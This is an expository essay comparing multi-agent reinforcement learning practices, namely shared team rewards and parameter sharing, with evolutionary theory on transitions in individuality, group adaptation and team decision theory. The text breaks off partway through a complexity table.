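# Shared team rewards and parameter sharing compared with evolutionary transitions in individuality

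## Shared rewards, shared parameters and the origin of new individuals in biology

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. To get the agents to work as a team, engineers often give them all the same reward for the team's result, run them all on the same neural network, and train them together. Evolutionary biologists study something that looks similar, though how far the similarity goes depends on details on both sides. At a few points in evolution, independent organisms such as single cells or solitary insects joined into groups so tightly bound that the group became an organism in its own right. Several of these transitions seem to have required the members to be genetically identical and to share a reproductive fate.

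### Four robots in a warehouse

In one benchmark, four simulated robots fetch shelves in a warehouse. In the version *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, a robot can turn left, turn right, move forward, or load and unload a shelf. The warehouse measures between 10 × 11 and 16 × 29 squares, and each robot sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. A robot earns a reward of 1 when it delivers a requested shelf, so most of its moves earn nothing.

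A robot's policy is the rule that picks its next action from what it has observed so far. Here the policy is a neural network, and the network's weights (also called parameters) are the numbers that training adjusts. As the robots act, the training program computes a numerical reward, and the reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that this amplifies the most rewarding behavior that the agent already shows occasionally. It helps little when the useful behavior almost never occurs by chance.

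If four warehouse robots deliver three, two, one and no shelves, and each is rewarded for its own deliveries, their scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Under a shared team reward, each robot scores 6. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) uses a shared reward of this kind in its model of cooperative learning, and a warehouse is one of its test environments. With a shared reward, no robot gains by taking a shelf from a better-placed teammate. However, the idle robot also learns from a score of 6, even though it did no work. Engineers call the task of working out who contributed what "credit assignment". In work closer to industry, at the company Dematic and the University of Edinburgh, Krnjaic, Steleac and Albrecht (2022) trained a manager agent and its workers together toward a global objective such as the warehouse's pick rate, as described in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement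 Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*.

Parameter sharing means that agents use the same network weights, whatever the reward. All four robots run the same network, but each feeds it a different view, so one drives down an empty aisle while another lifts a shelf. The practical reason for sharing is that learning is faster when every agent's experience updates a single network (Amato, 2024, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*). Engineers can also add each robot's number to its observation, a technique that *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also covers. The network can then learn one behavior for robot 1 and another for robot 4.

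Shared team rewards and parameter sharing can each be used without the other, but they are easy to confuse because engineers often combine them. Four copies of one network can each be rewarded for their own deliveries, and four separate networks can receive a common team reward. Amato describes two methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, that deliberately drop parameter sharing but keep the cooperative task.

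In centralized training with decentralized execution, the training program may use information that no single robot has, such as the positions of all four robots and of every requested shelf. After training, each robot acts on its own observations. A common arrangement adds a second network, the critic, which uses the extra information to estimate how much reward the team can still expect. The algorithm uses this estimate to adjust the robots' policies, and the engineers drop the critic once training ends. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), centralized training with decentralized execution is the dominant approach to cooperative multi-agent learning. Amato knows of no formal definition of the term and applies it to any method that gives agents information or coordination during learning that they lack afterwards, which includes parameter sharing. Training produces a joint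 policy, which is the robots' individual policies taken together.

Teams of language models now learn in much the same way. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters trained to operate as a small company, in which a chief-executive agent hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same weights, so a "Data Engineer" differs from the others only in its role description and the other material in its context. The training program adds up the reward across the whole company and gives every word fragment that any agent produces the same credit, without estimating which agents helped. *Avalon-M1* says the weights function "like a gene pool". Unlike the robots, these agents exchange messages and can read a teammate's full working record, so "decentralized execution" describes them only loosely.

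### How groups of organisms became organisms

Natural selection favors organisms that leave more descendants, yet a skin cell leaves none in the next generation and a honeybee worker rarely leaves any. Biologists explain both through evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which formerly independent reproducers become parts of a new, higher-level individual. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the wider framework of "major transitions" in 1995. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives the account used as the standard here.

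They set two conditions. First, the former individuals must be mutually dependent, meaning that they can no longer reproduce outside the larger unit. Second, conflict within the unit must be so slight that biologists can treat the whole as one organism maximizing its own fitness (reproductive success). Animals, plants, fungi, and red and brown algae meet both conditions. So do the colonies of honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and higher termites, which biologists call eusocial because some members reproduce while others work.

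Some groups meet one condition but not the other. Social aphids have negligible conflict, but they can still breed without their soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies, but 5 to 14 percent of individuals compete to become queens, which harms everyone. Human societies, on this account, meet neither condition.

West and colleagues divide a transition into two steps. First, a cooperative group forms, usually because the group defends itself better or does some job more efficiently than its members could alone. Then the group turns into an integrated individual as its members specialize, come to depend on one another, and communicate to coordinate their work. Biologists understand the first step fairly well but the second much less.

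The first step depends mainly on relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a given gene by common descent. Relatedness is 1 between members of a clone and 1/2 between full siblings in most sexual species. Hamilton's rule states that selection favors help when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient, *B* is the recipient's gain in reproduction and *C* is the helper's loss. Within a clone, selection therefore favors any help that increases the recipient's reproduction by more than it reduces the helper's.

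Most familiar animals are clonal because they pass through a single-cell bottleneck. The body grows from one fertilized egg, so its cells start out genetically identical. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains why repeating the bottleneck every generation matters. Mutations arise as cells divide, and some let a cell lineage multiply at the body's expense, as in cancer. But the next body again starts from one cell. If that cell carries an uncooperative mutation, the whole body consists of uncooperative cells and does badly against other bodies, so selection now acts among bodies rather than among the cells within one.

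Cells that are almost genetically identical can still come into conflict. The slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms its fruiting body when separate cells crawl together, and their average relatedness in nature is 0.98. Even so, some cells force their way into the reproductive spores and leave others to build the sterile stalk. Once a complex body exists, it also does not need a bottleneck in every generation. *Hydra* buds off new animals every few days, and laboratories have for decades kept strains of a flatworm that reproduce only by splitting. Howe and colleagues see such animals as a reason to rethink the idea that bodies are free of conflict.

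Within a body, the most basic division of labor is between germ and soma. Germ cells can leave descendants in the next generation, while somatic cells only serve the body. The volvocine algae show the benefit of this division. A volvocine cell cannot swim and reproduce at the same time for long, so in *Gonium* every cell has to switch between the two jobs. In *Volvox*, different cells do the two jobs, and the colonies grow larger. Where the split comes early in development, it also limits cheating, because a mutation in a somatic cell dies with the body.

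Insect colonies reached a similar result as families rather than clones. If a queen mates with one male for life, her offspring are on average as closely related to their siblings as they would be to their own young. Natural selection then favours helping whenever a helper adds more siblings than the number of offspring it could have produced alone. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts this condition but argues that families can have conflicts that clones do not, especially over who replaces the founding queen.

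Some colonies limit conflict by policing. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males, but other workers destroy these eggs so efficiently that workers gain little by laying them. Policing is the best-known example of repression of competition, in which group members differ genetically but have equal expected reproductive success. West and colleagues give repression of competition a limited role in the major transitions within a species, with the social bees, ants and wasps as the main exception. It is relevant to engineered teams because it aligns interests, as clonality does, without requiring identical members.

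### The proposed matches

The table pairs each training practice with the biological condition it most resembles.

| Training practice | Biological counterpart | Why they look alike | Where the match weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter sharing | Clonality | One set of weights, or one genome, governs every member | Cells in a body pick up separate mutations, while copies of a network do not drift apart; insect colonies are families |
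| Common team reward | Shared reproductive fate | No member can raise its own score at the team's expense | The score is a number that a program assigns, with no connection to descendants |
| Fixed roles, through an agent's number or a role description | Castes in a colony, cell types in a body | Members with the same weights or genes do different work | A new input can change an agent's role at once, and no role corresponds to the germ line |

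The middle row covers two kinds of team. A team of four identical networks with a common reward resembles a clonal body, while a team of four different networks with a common reward is closer to a colony with perfect policing, where members differ but none can gain an advantage over the others. Evidence about one kind of team may not apply to the other.

Mutual dependence, which has no row in the table, is the condition that trained teams most often fail to meet. A worker termite cannot found a lineage, but the weights behind a specialist in Avalon-M1 can do the whole job alone. Zarov and colleagues reserved 20 percent of their training runs for a single agent. In biological terms, such a team looks facultative, like the slime mold, which lives as separate cells until conditions turn harsh.

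Trained teams also need not reproduce. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) distinguishes a unit's physiological component, its working as an integrated system, from its evolutionary component, its ability to take part in natural selection. Mules and sterile worker insects have the first without the second. A warehouse team could likewise work as an integrated whole without belonging to any lineage, although it does not grow or maintain itself as a mule does. The absence of offspring therefore does not by itself rule out the comparison, but it does remove the process that gives the biological terms their meaning, because "fitness" in a transition depends on which groups leave more groups behind.

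Some training methods faintly resemble that process. For most of its tasks, Avalon-M1's training compared 16 attempts by whole organizations at the same task and reinforced what the better ones did. This is a kind of competition between groups, but one model produced all the attempts, so the competing teams did not have different weights.

The other large difference is that a designer sets the reward. Biologists have to explain common interest, because a mating system or a bottleneck had to produce it and mutation continually erodes it. An engineer creates it with one line of code. Zarov and colleagues even penalized their model for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed, so they also partly decided whether a group should form. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues use the term "manual alignment" for arrangements in which people align the incentives by hand. They group cooperative multi-agent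 learning with these methods and judge that all of them tend to be brittle and to generalize poorly to new situations.

Designers do not always set the whole reward. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) describes agents made of two networks, one that chooses actions and one that computes the agent's internal reward. The action networks evolved according to each individual's own score. All players in an episode shared one reward network, and the reward networks evolved according to the group's total score. Selection between groups therefore produced part of the incentive, though people still wrote the rules of the game.

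### Three questions to keep apart

This comparison is clearer if we ask separately whether the members' interests coincide, whether the team performs well, and whether the team is itself an agent with a goal. Much of the confusion comes from treating good team performance as proof of a common interest, or a common interest as proof of a collective mind.

Interests coincide when the same outcome is best for every member. Bourke defines conflict as a difference between the outcomes that would maximize each party's inclusive fitness (its effect on its own reproduction plus that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness). Members can behave peacefully even when their interests differ. Workers in a colony whose queen mated several times would do best by favoring full sisters over half-sisters when they rear new queens, but they cannot tell the two apart, so the potential conflict does not appear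 in their behavior. A common team reward gives every agent the same training score. If two robots trained this way block each other in an aisle, they are failing to coordinate, and neither can gain from the blockage.

A team's performance needs more than one measure. In one of Cardei and colleagues' test environments, agents chose among tasks scattered over a map. When several picked the same task, the nearest kept it and the others lost their turn. Teams with almost the same total reward differed widely in how they coordinated. Adding a penalty for such clashes could change the agents' behavior while hardly changing the reward from the task. Anyone who looks only at the team's score may miss duplicated work or a member that contributes little.

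Whether the team is an agent depends on the definition of agency. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a behavioral test, under which a group is a collective agent to the extent that treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does, even if its members want different things. In the paper's simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries had different preferences about pollution. When each country followed its median voter, treating the countries as single agents cut the prediction error by 88.6 percent against a simple baseline. When one randomly drawn citizen decided, the same approach did worse than the baseline. West and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a group as a maximizing agent only where internal conflict is negligible. A team could therefore qualify under one standard but not the other.

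Formal theory is most useful for questions about members' interests. Given a reward scheme or a pattern of relatedness, a proof can establish whether members' best outcomes coincide, but it doesn't show whether a particular learning algorithm will find the best joint policy. Controlled experiments are better for studying performance because researchers can change one condition and hold the rest fixed. For example, they can give the robots separate networks while keeping the common reward. Experiments can also provide evidence about agency by testing whether a team still pursues an apparent goal after researchers change its surroundings.

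Observing agent groups in use can reveal behavior that no one thought to test for. It provides weak evidence about causes, because outside observers often do not know whether the agents share weights or what rewards they were trained on. Philosophical argument cannot establish how any team behaves, but it can clarify what would count as a goal of the team's own. In particular, it can address whether it is enough that attributing the goal to the team successfully predicts its behavior, or whether the team must also represent the goal somewhere.

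## Evolutionary theory: when a group counts as a maximizing agent

Biologists often predict what an animal will do by asking what would maximize its inclusive fitness. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) worked out when biologists can similarly treat a whole group as if it chose its traits to maximize its own reproduction, which they call the "group as maximizing agent" analogy. Gardner and Grafen found the analogy fully justified for groups of clones, partly justified for groups whose members cannot outreproduce one another, and unjustified for other groups.

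They also distinguish group selection from group adaptation, which they think earlier work had confused. Group selection is a change in gene frequencies caused by some groups reproducing more than others. Group adaptation also requires selection to shape the group's traits as if for the purpose of group reproduction. A population can therefore undergo group selection without having any group adaptations.

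### Selection between and within groups

In Gardner and Grafen's model, a large population is divided into groups of equal size, and all social interaction takes place within groups. The members' genes determine the group's traits, which in turn determine its expected number of offspring. The model leaves out mutation and genes that bias their own transmission, because these tend to erode adaptation and Gardner and Grafen wanted the conditions most favorable to it.

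They track evolution with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and extended to groups in 1972. In its simplest form, the expected change in a gene's frequency equals the covariance between carrying the gene and reproducing. The covariance is positive if carriers have more offspring than average and negative if they have fewer. In a population made up of groups, it splits into two parts:

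expected change = cov(*W*, *P*) + E[cov(*w*, *p*)]

Here *p* is the frequency of the gene in an individual, and *w* is that individual's expected number of offspring, relative to the population average. *P* and *W* are the averages of *p* and *w* for a group. The term cov(*W*, *P*) measures between-group selection by comparing groups with one another. The term E[cov(*w*, *p*)] measures within-group selection by comparing individuals with their group mates and averaging the result over all groups.

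In a made-up population of two groups with four members each, group A has three helpers and group B has one. Each member has a baseline of 0.6 expected offspring. Each helper adds 0.25 to every member of its group, including itself, but loses 0.2 by helping. In group A, each helper has 1.15 expected offspring and the non-helper has 1.35. In group B, the helper has 0.65 and each non-helper has 0.85. Helpers have fewer expected offspring than non-helpers in both groups, which lowers their share of the population by 3.75 percentage points. But group A averages 1.2 offspring per member and group B averages 0.8, which raises the helpers' share by 5 points. Overall, helpers increase from 50 to 51.25 percent of the population.

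Between-group selection is stronger in this example, but Gardner and Grafen would still not call helping a group adaptation, because selection also acts within the groups. Their theory supports group adaptation only where the within-group term is zero, and they study two conditions that make it zero. In a clonal group, members do not differ in *p*. Under repression of competition, members may differ in *p* but all have the same *w*. In either case, *p* and *w* cannot covary within the group. Repression of competition is compatible with sterile workers because it equalizes members' reproductive prospects, not the number of offspring each one has.

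Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, restates the requirement as a theorem. Natural selection raises average group fitness by exactly the genetic variance in fitness among groups if and only if no selection takes place within them. Gardner's example of a group that qualifies is the Portuguese man-of-war, a jellyfish-like colony of clonally related animals with almost no genetic variation among them.

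### Six links between selection and a goal

Gardner and Grafen define what it means for a group to have a goal by borrowing the optimization program from economics. It consists of a strategy, the set of available strategies, and an objective function that scores each one. In the biological version, the agent is the group, its strategy is its set of traits, and the score is its expected reproduction. Writing down such a program does not imply that the group's traits maximize its expected reproduction.

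The program becomes useful if facts about a group's success correspond to facts about how genes spread. Gardner and Grafen test whether six such correspondences, which Grafen had earlier established for individual organisms, also hold for groups.

| Correspondence | Clonal groups | Repression of competition | General case |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. If all groups are optimal, no gene frequency has an expected change | Yes | Yes | No |
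| II. If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | Yes | Yes | No |
| III. If all groups are equally suboptimal, no gene frequency has an expected change | Yes | Yes | No |
| IV. If all groups are equally suboptimal, at least one new variant would spread if it were introduced | Yes | No | No |
| V. If groups differ in how close they are to the optimum, each gene's expected change equals its covariance with group fitness | Yes | Yes | No |
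| VI. If no gene frequency has an expected change and no new variant could spread, all groups are optimal | Yes | No | No |

Most of the proofs are short. If all groups are equally fit, *W* does not vary, so its covariance with any gene is zero, which proves correspondences I and III. Correspondence II holds because a newcomer cannot be fitter than groups that already have the highest possible fitness. Correspondence V is the Price equation without its within-group term. Correspondence VI follows from IV and V. If no gene frequency is changing, the groups must be equally fit, and if they were equally fit but suboptimal, some variant could still spread.

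In the general case, selection within groups can change gene frequencies even when the groups reproduce equally. If groups A and B had two helpers each, neither would outreproduce the other, but non-helpers would spread in both, contrary to III. Anyone who looked only at the groups' reproduction would wrongly predict no change.

Gardner and Grafen do not expect selection within groups to be exactly zero in any real species. They point out that the theory of individual adaptation also rests on idealizations, such as fair transmission of genes, but works well in practice. They therefore accept group adaptation where selection within groups is negligible, which they think is true of some species but clearly not of most.

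They also chose group reproduction as the objective mainly because earlier writers had done so. A group counterpart of inclusive fitness might justify the analogy in more cases, and they call finding one a research priority. A later paper, *Adaptation, fitness and the selection-optimality links*, suggests treating the correspondences as axioms for the concept of fitness.

### Why a group can get stuck below its best

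Correspondence IV fails under repression of competition because the variants that would produce a better group trait may never occur together. In one example, groups have two members, who always have equal expected reproduction. Everyone is of type Z, and a pair of Zs has 10 expected offspring. An X and a Y would do complementary jobs and have 14 expected offspring as a pair, but a pair made up of a Z and either an X or a Y would have only 9.

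If X and Y each make up one in a thousand individuals and pairs form at random, an X meets a Y about once in a thousand times. Almost every X is in a pair that does worse than a resident pair, so X declines, and Y declines for the same reason. The population stays at 10 although 14 is possible. This state is stable but not optimal, so correspondence VI fails too. No member ever gains at its partner's expense, so the best group trait can fail to evolve even without any conflict. A close parallel in team theory is the person-by-person optimum, which no member can improve on by changing alone.

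Gardner and Grafen claim only that improvement is not guaranteed, not that it is impossible. For example, if an X paired with a Z had 11 expected offspring instead of 9, X could spread at once and Y might follow.

In a clonal group, one genetic change alters every member. Suppose a new genotype makes a cell do X's job in one position and Y's job in another. A group founded by that genotype contains only copies of it, so the group has the better trait from the start and its expected number of offspring is 14. Clonality removes the need to bring the right partners together, but it does not help if the best group needs members that differ in ways no single genotype could produce. The proof assumes that a single genotype can produce the best group trait.

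### Adaptation, optimality and policing

A group adaptation need not be optimal. Gardner and Grafen measure optimality by how close a group's fitness comes to the best it could achieve, but whether a trait is an adaptation depends on the selection that produced it. A trait that evolved for the group's reproduction is a group adaptation even if selection has not had time to perfect it. Gardner illustrates this with the theologian William Paley's observation that the intricate parts of even a broken watch show that it has a purpose. A trait that evolved for another reason but happens to help the group contributes to optimality without being a group adaptation.

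The same distinction applies to trained teams: four robots that each learned to deliver shelves for themselves might also produce a high total.

Gardner and Grafen also argue that policing and high relatedness are causes of group adaptation, not examples of it. By their definition, group adaptation begins only once something has removed selection within the group, so whatever removed it must have evolved in another way. They explain honeybee policing through the inclusive fitness of the individual workers that do it, whose interests need not match those of the colony. They also deny that a sterile caste defines a superorganism (a group with adaptations of its own). A clonal group can be a superorganism without any sterile members, and sterile workers can still conflict with their queen over the ratio of males to females.

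In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, Sober and Wilson (2011) reject the argument about policing. Punishing a cheater can benefit the group while putting the punisher at a disadvantage, so they argue that such punishment needs group selection to evolve and is a group adaptation if it becomes nearly universal. Group selection may produce a superorganism, but it can operate before one exists. Sober and Wilson call a trait a group adaptation if it evolved because group selection dominated, even if some selection within groups opposed it. Between-group selection was the stronger force in the made-up population of helpers, so they would call helping a group adaptation if it became nearly universal for that reason.

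Sober and Wilson also object to the special status that Gardner and Grafen give to individuals. Because selection always favors traits that raise inclusive fitness, Gardner and Grafen treat individuals as adapted even in a clonal group, where there is no selection between members. Sober and Wilson hold that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, a principle they take from the biologist George Williams.

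In *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, the philosopher Ellen Clarke concludes that neither side of this dispute makes the logical error the other alleges. The two sides set different thresholds. Sober and Wilson require group selection to outweigh individual selection, while Gardner and Grafen require individual selection within groups to be absent or negligible. Clarke finds that Gardner and Grafen avoid contradiction only by using "adaptation" in two senses without saying so. Sober and Wilson allow groups to have adaptations without being organisms, and Clarke thinks they leave the role of the organism unclear.

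Clarke notes that Gardner and Grafen can explain policing without relying on group adaptation. Workers may gain by eating other workers' eggs because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Policing would then arise from conflict within the colony and later suppress that conflict.

Clarke thinks that whether a group contains conflict is a matter of fact, even if other parts of the question are matters of definition. When a group has no conflict, as with the cells of a pig, biologists can count the whole animal instead of its cells without changing their predictions about pig evolution. When there is conflict, treating the group as one unit gives wrong answers. In the wider debate over group selection, laboratory and field studies have shown that populations respond to it, but *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* describes the claim that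 it produces group adaptations as highly controversial.

### Colonies with a queen and workers

Gardner and Grafen's model counts all members as interchangeable, which suits insect colonies poorly. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) extends the model to colonies in which one queen does all the reproducing. Selection within the colony is then impossible, and all six correspondences hold whether the colony's traits are determined by the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both.

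If the queen's genes control everything, the workers are in effect an extension of her body, and the result is the same as for an individual organism. If the workers' genes control the colony, only the queen still passes genes on, so a gene that makes workers build a better nest can spread only if the queen tends to carry it too. Without any relatedness between queen and workers, correspondence V holds only trivially, because the equation correctly gives a change of zero. If control is shared, the workers' contribution can evolve on the same condition, and any relatedness above zero is enough.

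Colonies with permanently distinct castes have arisen only in lineages whose queens mated with one male, yet queens in many of these lineages later came to mate with several. Twyman and Gardner's theory may help explain this later change. It holds that once workers have stopped reproducing, the colony can remain a maximizing agent even if relatedness falls. Selection can then favor multiple mating if it benefits the colony, for instance by giving the queen enough sperm to produce a larger workforce. The theory does not explain how such colonies first arose.

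Its assumptions are also strict. A single queen has a complete monopoly on reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other species, workers can lay male eggs or several queens share a nest. Either arrangement allows selection within the colony, so all six correspondences fail. Strictly applied, the assumptions exclude even the honeybee, although policing keeps selection among its workers very weak.

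### Is clonality really the stronger case?

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, accept the general method but question the ranking of clonal groups above groups with repressed competition, beginning with correspondence IV. Grafen's earlier proof for individual organisms assumes that mutation can produce any possible trait, even one that requires several mutations at once. One could equally assume that several members of a group mutate together, and IV would then also hold under repression of competition. They grant that the assumption may be less realistic for groups, but regard that as an empirical matter.

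Twyman and Gardner propose a different way to make IV hold. They introduce whole groups of the new type, which might arrive by migration, instead of single variant individuals. They suggest that this could fully justify the analogy under repression of competition. In the example of X and Y, a ready-made pair would have an expected 14 offspring. But its advantage would last only if its descendants also formed XY pairs, because offspring that scattered and paired at random would mostly end up with Zs.

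Okasha and Paternotte also find the phrase "no scope for selection" ambiguous. Gardner and Grafen use it to mean that no change in gene frequency is expected, but this could apply only to genes that actually vary in the population, or also to neutral mutations that might arise.

If only existing variation counts, clonal groups satisfy every correspondence, but groups with repressed competition can violate correspondence V. Suppose groups of four come in three kinds, AAAA, BBBB and AABB, and the mixed groups reproduce most. If AAAA and BBBB groups are equally common, neither A nor B increases, even though the groups differ in fitness.

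If possible neutral mutations count too, the ranking reverses. Members of a clone may have unequal prospects, perhaps because some receive more help. A neutral mutation in a favored member would then tend to become more common even if every group were optimal, contrary to I. Repression of competition rules this out because it gives all members equal prospects. Okasha and Paternotte do not say which meaning is better, so whether clonality is superior depends partly on which definition is used.

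Okasha and Paternotte also worry that the correspondences can hold in groups whose members do nothing together. Williams contrasted a fleet herd of deer with a herd of fleet deer, where the herd may do well only because each animal runs fast. Similarly, a clone of aphids with no social behavior can meet Gardner and Grafen's conditions. Okasha and Paternotte say that its members have identical fates but not a common fate. They propose a test in which we imagine changing one member's genes. If its fitness then departs from that of its group mates because of its own genes, the original equality was a by-product of their similarity. If their fitnesses still move together, some mechanism ties them together. The test has to be hypothetical because the members of a real clone do not differ, so there is no variation to compare statistically.

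### The four kinds of trained team

The theory suggests a way to sort trained teams by whether they share weights and whether they share a reward.

| | Common team reward | Individual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Clonality together with repression of competition: all six correspondences | Clonality alone: all six in biology, but a poor match for training |
| Separate weights | Repression of competition: four correspondences | General case: none |

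The comparison is an analogy, because Gardner and Grafen's proofs concern gene frequencies and do not carry over to a program that adjusts network weights. The table is a source of hypotheses, which researchers have also tested with evolved robot teams.

The match is weakest when agents share weights but receive individual rewards, because sharing weights does not align the agents' training incentives the way clonality aligns the interests of cells. A gene's evolutionary success depends on its copies in every body that carries them, so a clone's members gain by helping one another. Training on individual rewards credits an action only with the reward of the agent that took it, so two copies of one network can learn to race each other for the same shelf.

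The match is closer when the agents have separate weights and a common reward. A common reward goes further than repression of competition, because it equalizes the agents' scores in every episode, not only on average. The team may still miss a better joint policy that requires two robots to change together. But the argument about rare variants does not apply directly, because an algorithm can adjust all four networks in the same update, while X and Y had to meet by chance.

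An engineer can apply Okasha and Paternotte's test by altering one robot's network and seeing whose reward changes. A team with a common reward passes automatically. Four robots in four separate warehouses would also pass if a program rewarded each of them for their total deliveries, so agents can share a common fate without ever interacting.

Twyman and Gardner's condition on relatedness also has a rough counterpart in teams of trained networks. A worker's gene can improve only if the colony's success affects how many copies of it the queen passes on. Similarly, if engineers train one network in a team and freeze the others, a common reward cannot improve the frozen ones, however much they contribute to the result.

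Correspondence V requires groups that differ and compete to reproduce, so it has no counterpart when an engineer trains a single team. The team also has a common reward before it has learned anything. In Gardner and Grafen's terms, this reward resembles policing, a condition that could make the team's behavior serve a single goal. Its presence is therefore not evidence that training has produced such behavior.

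## Team theory and decentralized decision models: what identical payoffs guarantee

The economist Jacob Marschak introduced the theory of teams in 1955, decades before engineers trained groups with a single goal, and developed it with Roy Radner. In this theory, a team is a group whose members all want the same outcome but know different things. They share one payoff function. Each member makes its own observation and follows a decision rule that turns the observation into an action. According to Arrow's *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982), the team problem is to choose all the rules in advance to maximize the expected payoff.

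A common payoff guarantees that team members never disagree about which of two sets of rules is better. It also makes the best set stable, because no member can raise its own payoff above the team's maximum. But it does not guarantee that the team will find the best set or that anyone could compute it in a reasonable time.

### Losses without conflict

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, notes that a team has no incentive problem by definition, and asks how a firm could get its managers to behave like a team. One answer is to pay each manager a fixed salary plus any positive share of the firm's total profit. The best joint strategy is then an equilibrium, meaning no manager gains by departing from it while the others keep to it. The head of the firm needs to know only the total profit. But the scheme does not distinguish good managers from bad ones, because everyone shares the loss from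 one manager's mistake. Groves's model also assumes that managers don't mind working hard. If they did, incentive problems would return.

Even a team whose members share the same goal can lose a lot because they lack information. In Arrow's example, each manager controls one resource and knows only how much of it is available. Making one unit of a joint product takes one unit of every resource, and each resource also has a less valuable use of its own. Suppose there are two managers, and each one's supply is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. A unit of the joint product is worth 1, and a unit of either resource is worth 0.3 in its other use. If both managers knew both supplies, each would commit an amount equal to the smaller one, because a matched pair of units earns 1 in the joint product and only 0.6 elsewhere.

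Arrow proves that without this knowledge, the best rule is for every manager to commit its whole supply up to a common cap and put the rest to the other use. Raising the cap slightly increases the joint product only if both supplies exceed it, but each manager whose supply exceeds it gives up 0.3 per extra unit committed. If *P* is the chance that one manager's supply exceeds the cap, the expected gain per unit increase in the cap is *P*² and the expected loss is 0.6*P*. These are equal when *P* is 0.6, which makes the best cap 40 with these numbers. The team then earns 36.9 on average, compared with 43.3 under full information and 30 with no joint product.

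### Radner's theorem

The best joint policy is always a person-by-person optimum, but worse policies can be too. If one of Arrow's managers commits nothing, the other should also commit nothing, because one resource alone produces nothing. In the numerical example, every common cap from 0 to 70 is a person-by-person optimum, but only a cap of 40 is best for the team. At a cap of 20, a manager who committed more would waste the extra units, and at a cap of 60, a manager who committed less would too often leave the other's units unmatched.

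Radner worked out when this cannot happen. Radner and Marschak (1955), in *Team Decision Problems*, circulated an early version of the work as a discussion paper, and the published version of 1962 became the standard reference. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, give a somewhat more general form of the theorem, which has these conditions:

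- The team is static, meaning that no member's action affects what another member observes.
- Each member's action is a number, or a list of numbers, that can vary continuously.
- The team's cost is a convex and continuously differentiable function of all the actions taken together, and the expected cost has a lower bound.
- The joint policy has a finite expected cost, and a further technical condition keeps certain other expectations finite.
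- The joint policy is stationary. Given what each member observes, the expected cost has a slope of zero with respect to that member's action.

Under these conditions, the joint policy is a team optimum, and it is the only one if the cost is strictly convex. If the team maximizes a payoff instead of minimizing a cost, "concave" replaces "convex".

A convex function is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom. If a team moves gradually from one joint policy to another, its expected cost traces a convex curve, and a convex curve that is level at the start never falls later. When the cost is differentiable, the first-order effects of members' small changes add up, so if no member's change has such an effect alone, no combination of changes has one either. Arrow's payoff is concave, but it has a kink wherever the managers commit equal amounts. At a cap of 20, each manager would lose by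 raising its commitment alone, but both would gain if they raised their commitments together.

Radner's work shows that if the cost is quadratic and all the random variables are Gaussian, each member's best rule is a linear function of its observation. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts this special case with the general one-shot team problem, which it credits Tsitsiklis and Athans with proving NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently).

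Most trained teams fall outside Radner's theorem. A warehouse robot chooses from a short list of actions, whereas the theorem depends on a continuous range of choices, as de Waal and van Schuppen (2000) explain in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*. They studied computers that either run a task or pass it to another machine. For some two-member problems of this type, they found a substitute for convexity that shows which direction to search from any person-by-person optimum to find the optimum. The warehouse robots also affect what their teammates see, so their team is not static.

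### Why planning for a team is hard

The standard model for such teams is the Dec-POMDP, or decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it and establish how hard it is to solve. (The date is that of the online copy; the journal version of the result appeared in 2002.) For *m* agents, the model consists of:

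- a finite set of states *S*, with a starting state *s*₀;
- a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations for each agent;
- transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ᵐ), which give the chance of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ when the agents take actions *a*¹ to *a*ᵐ;
- one reward function *R*(*s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ᵐ) for the whole team;
- observation probabilities *O*(*o*¹, …, *o*ᵐ | *a*¹, …, *a*ᵐ, *s*′), which give the chance that the agents receive observations *o*¹ to *o*ᵐ;
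- a number of time steps *T*.

An agent's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations it might have made. The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. In the warehouse, the state includes the positions of all robots and shelves, but each robot observes only its own surroundings.

Bernstein and colleagues compare the problem with two single-agent models. They ask how hard it is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given total reward, assuming fewer time steps than states.

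| Model | Who acts | What each agent observes | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | One agent | The full state | P-complete |
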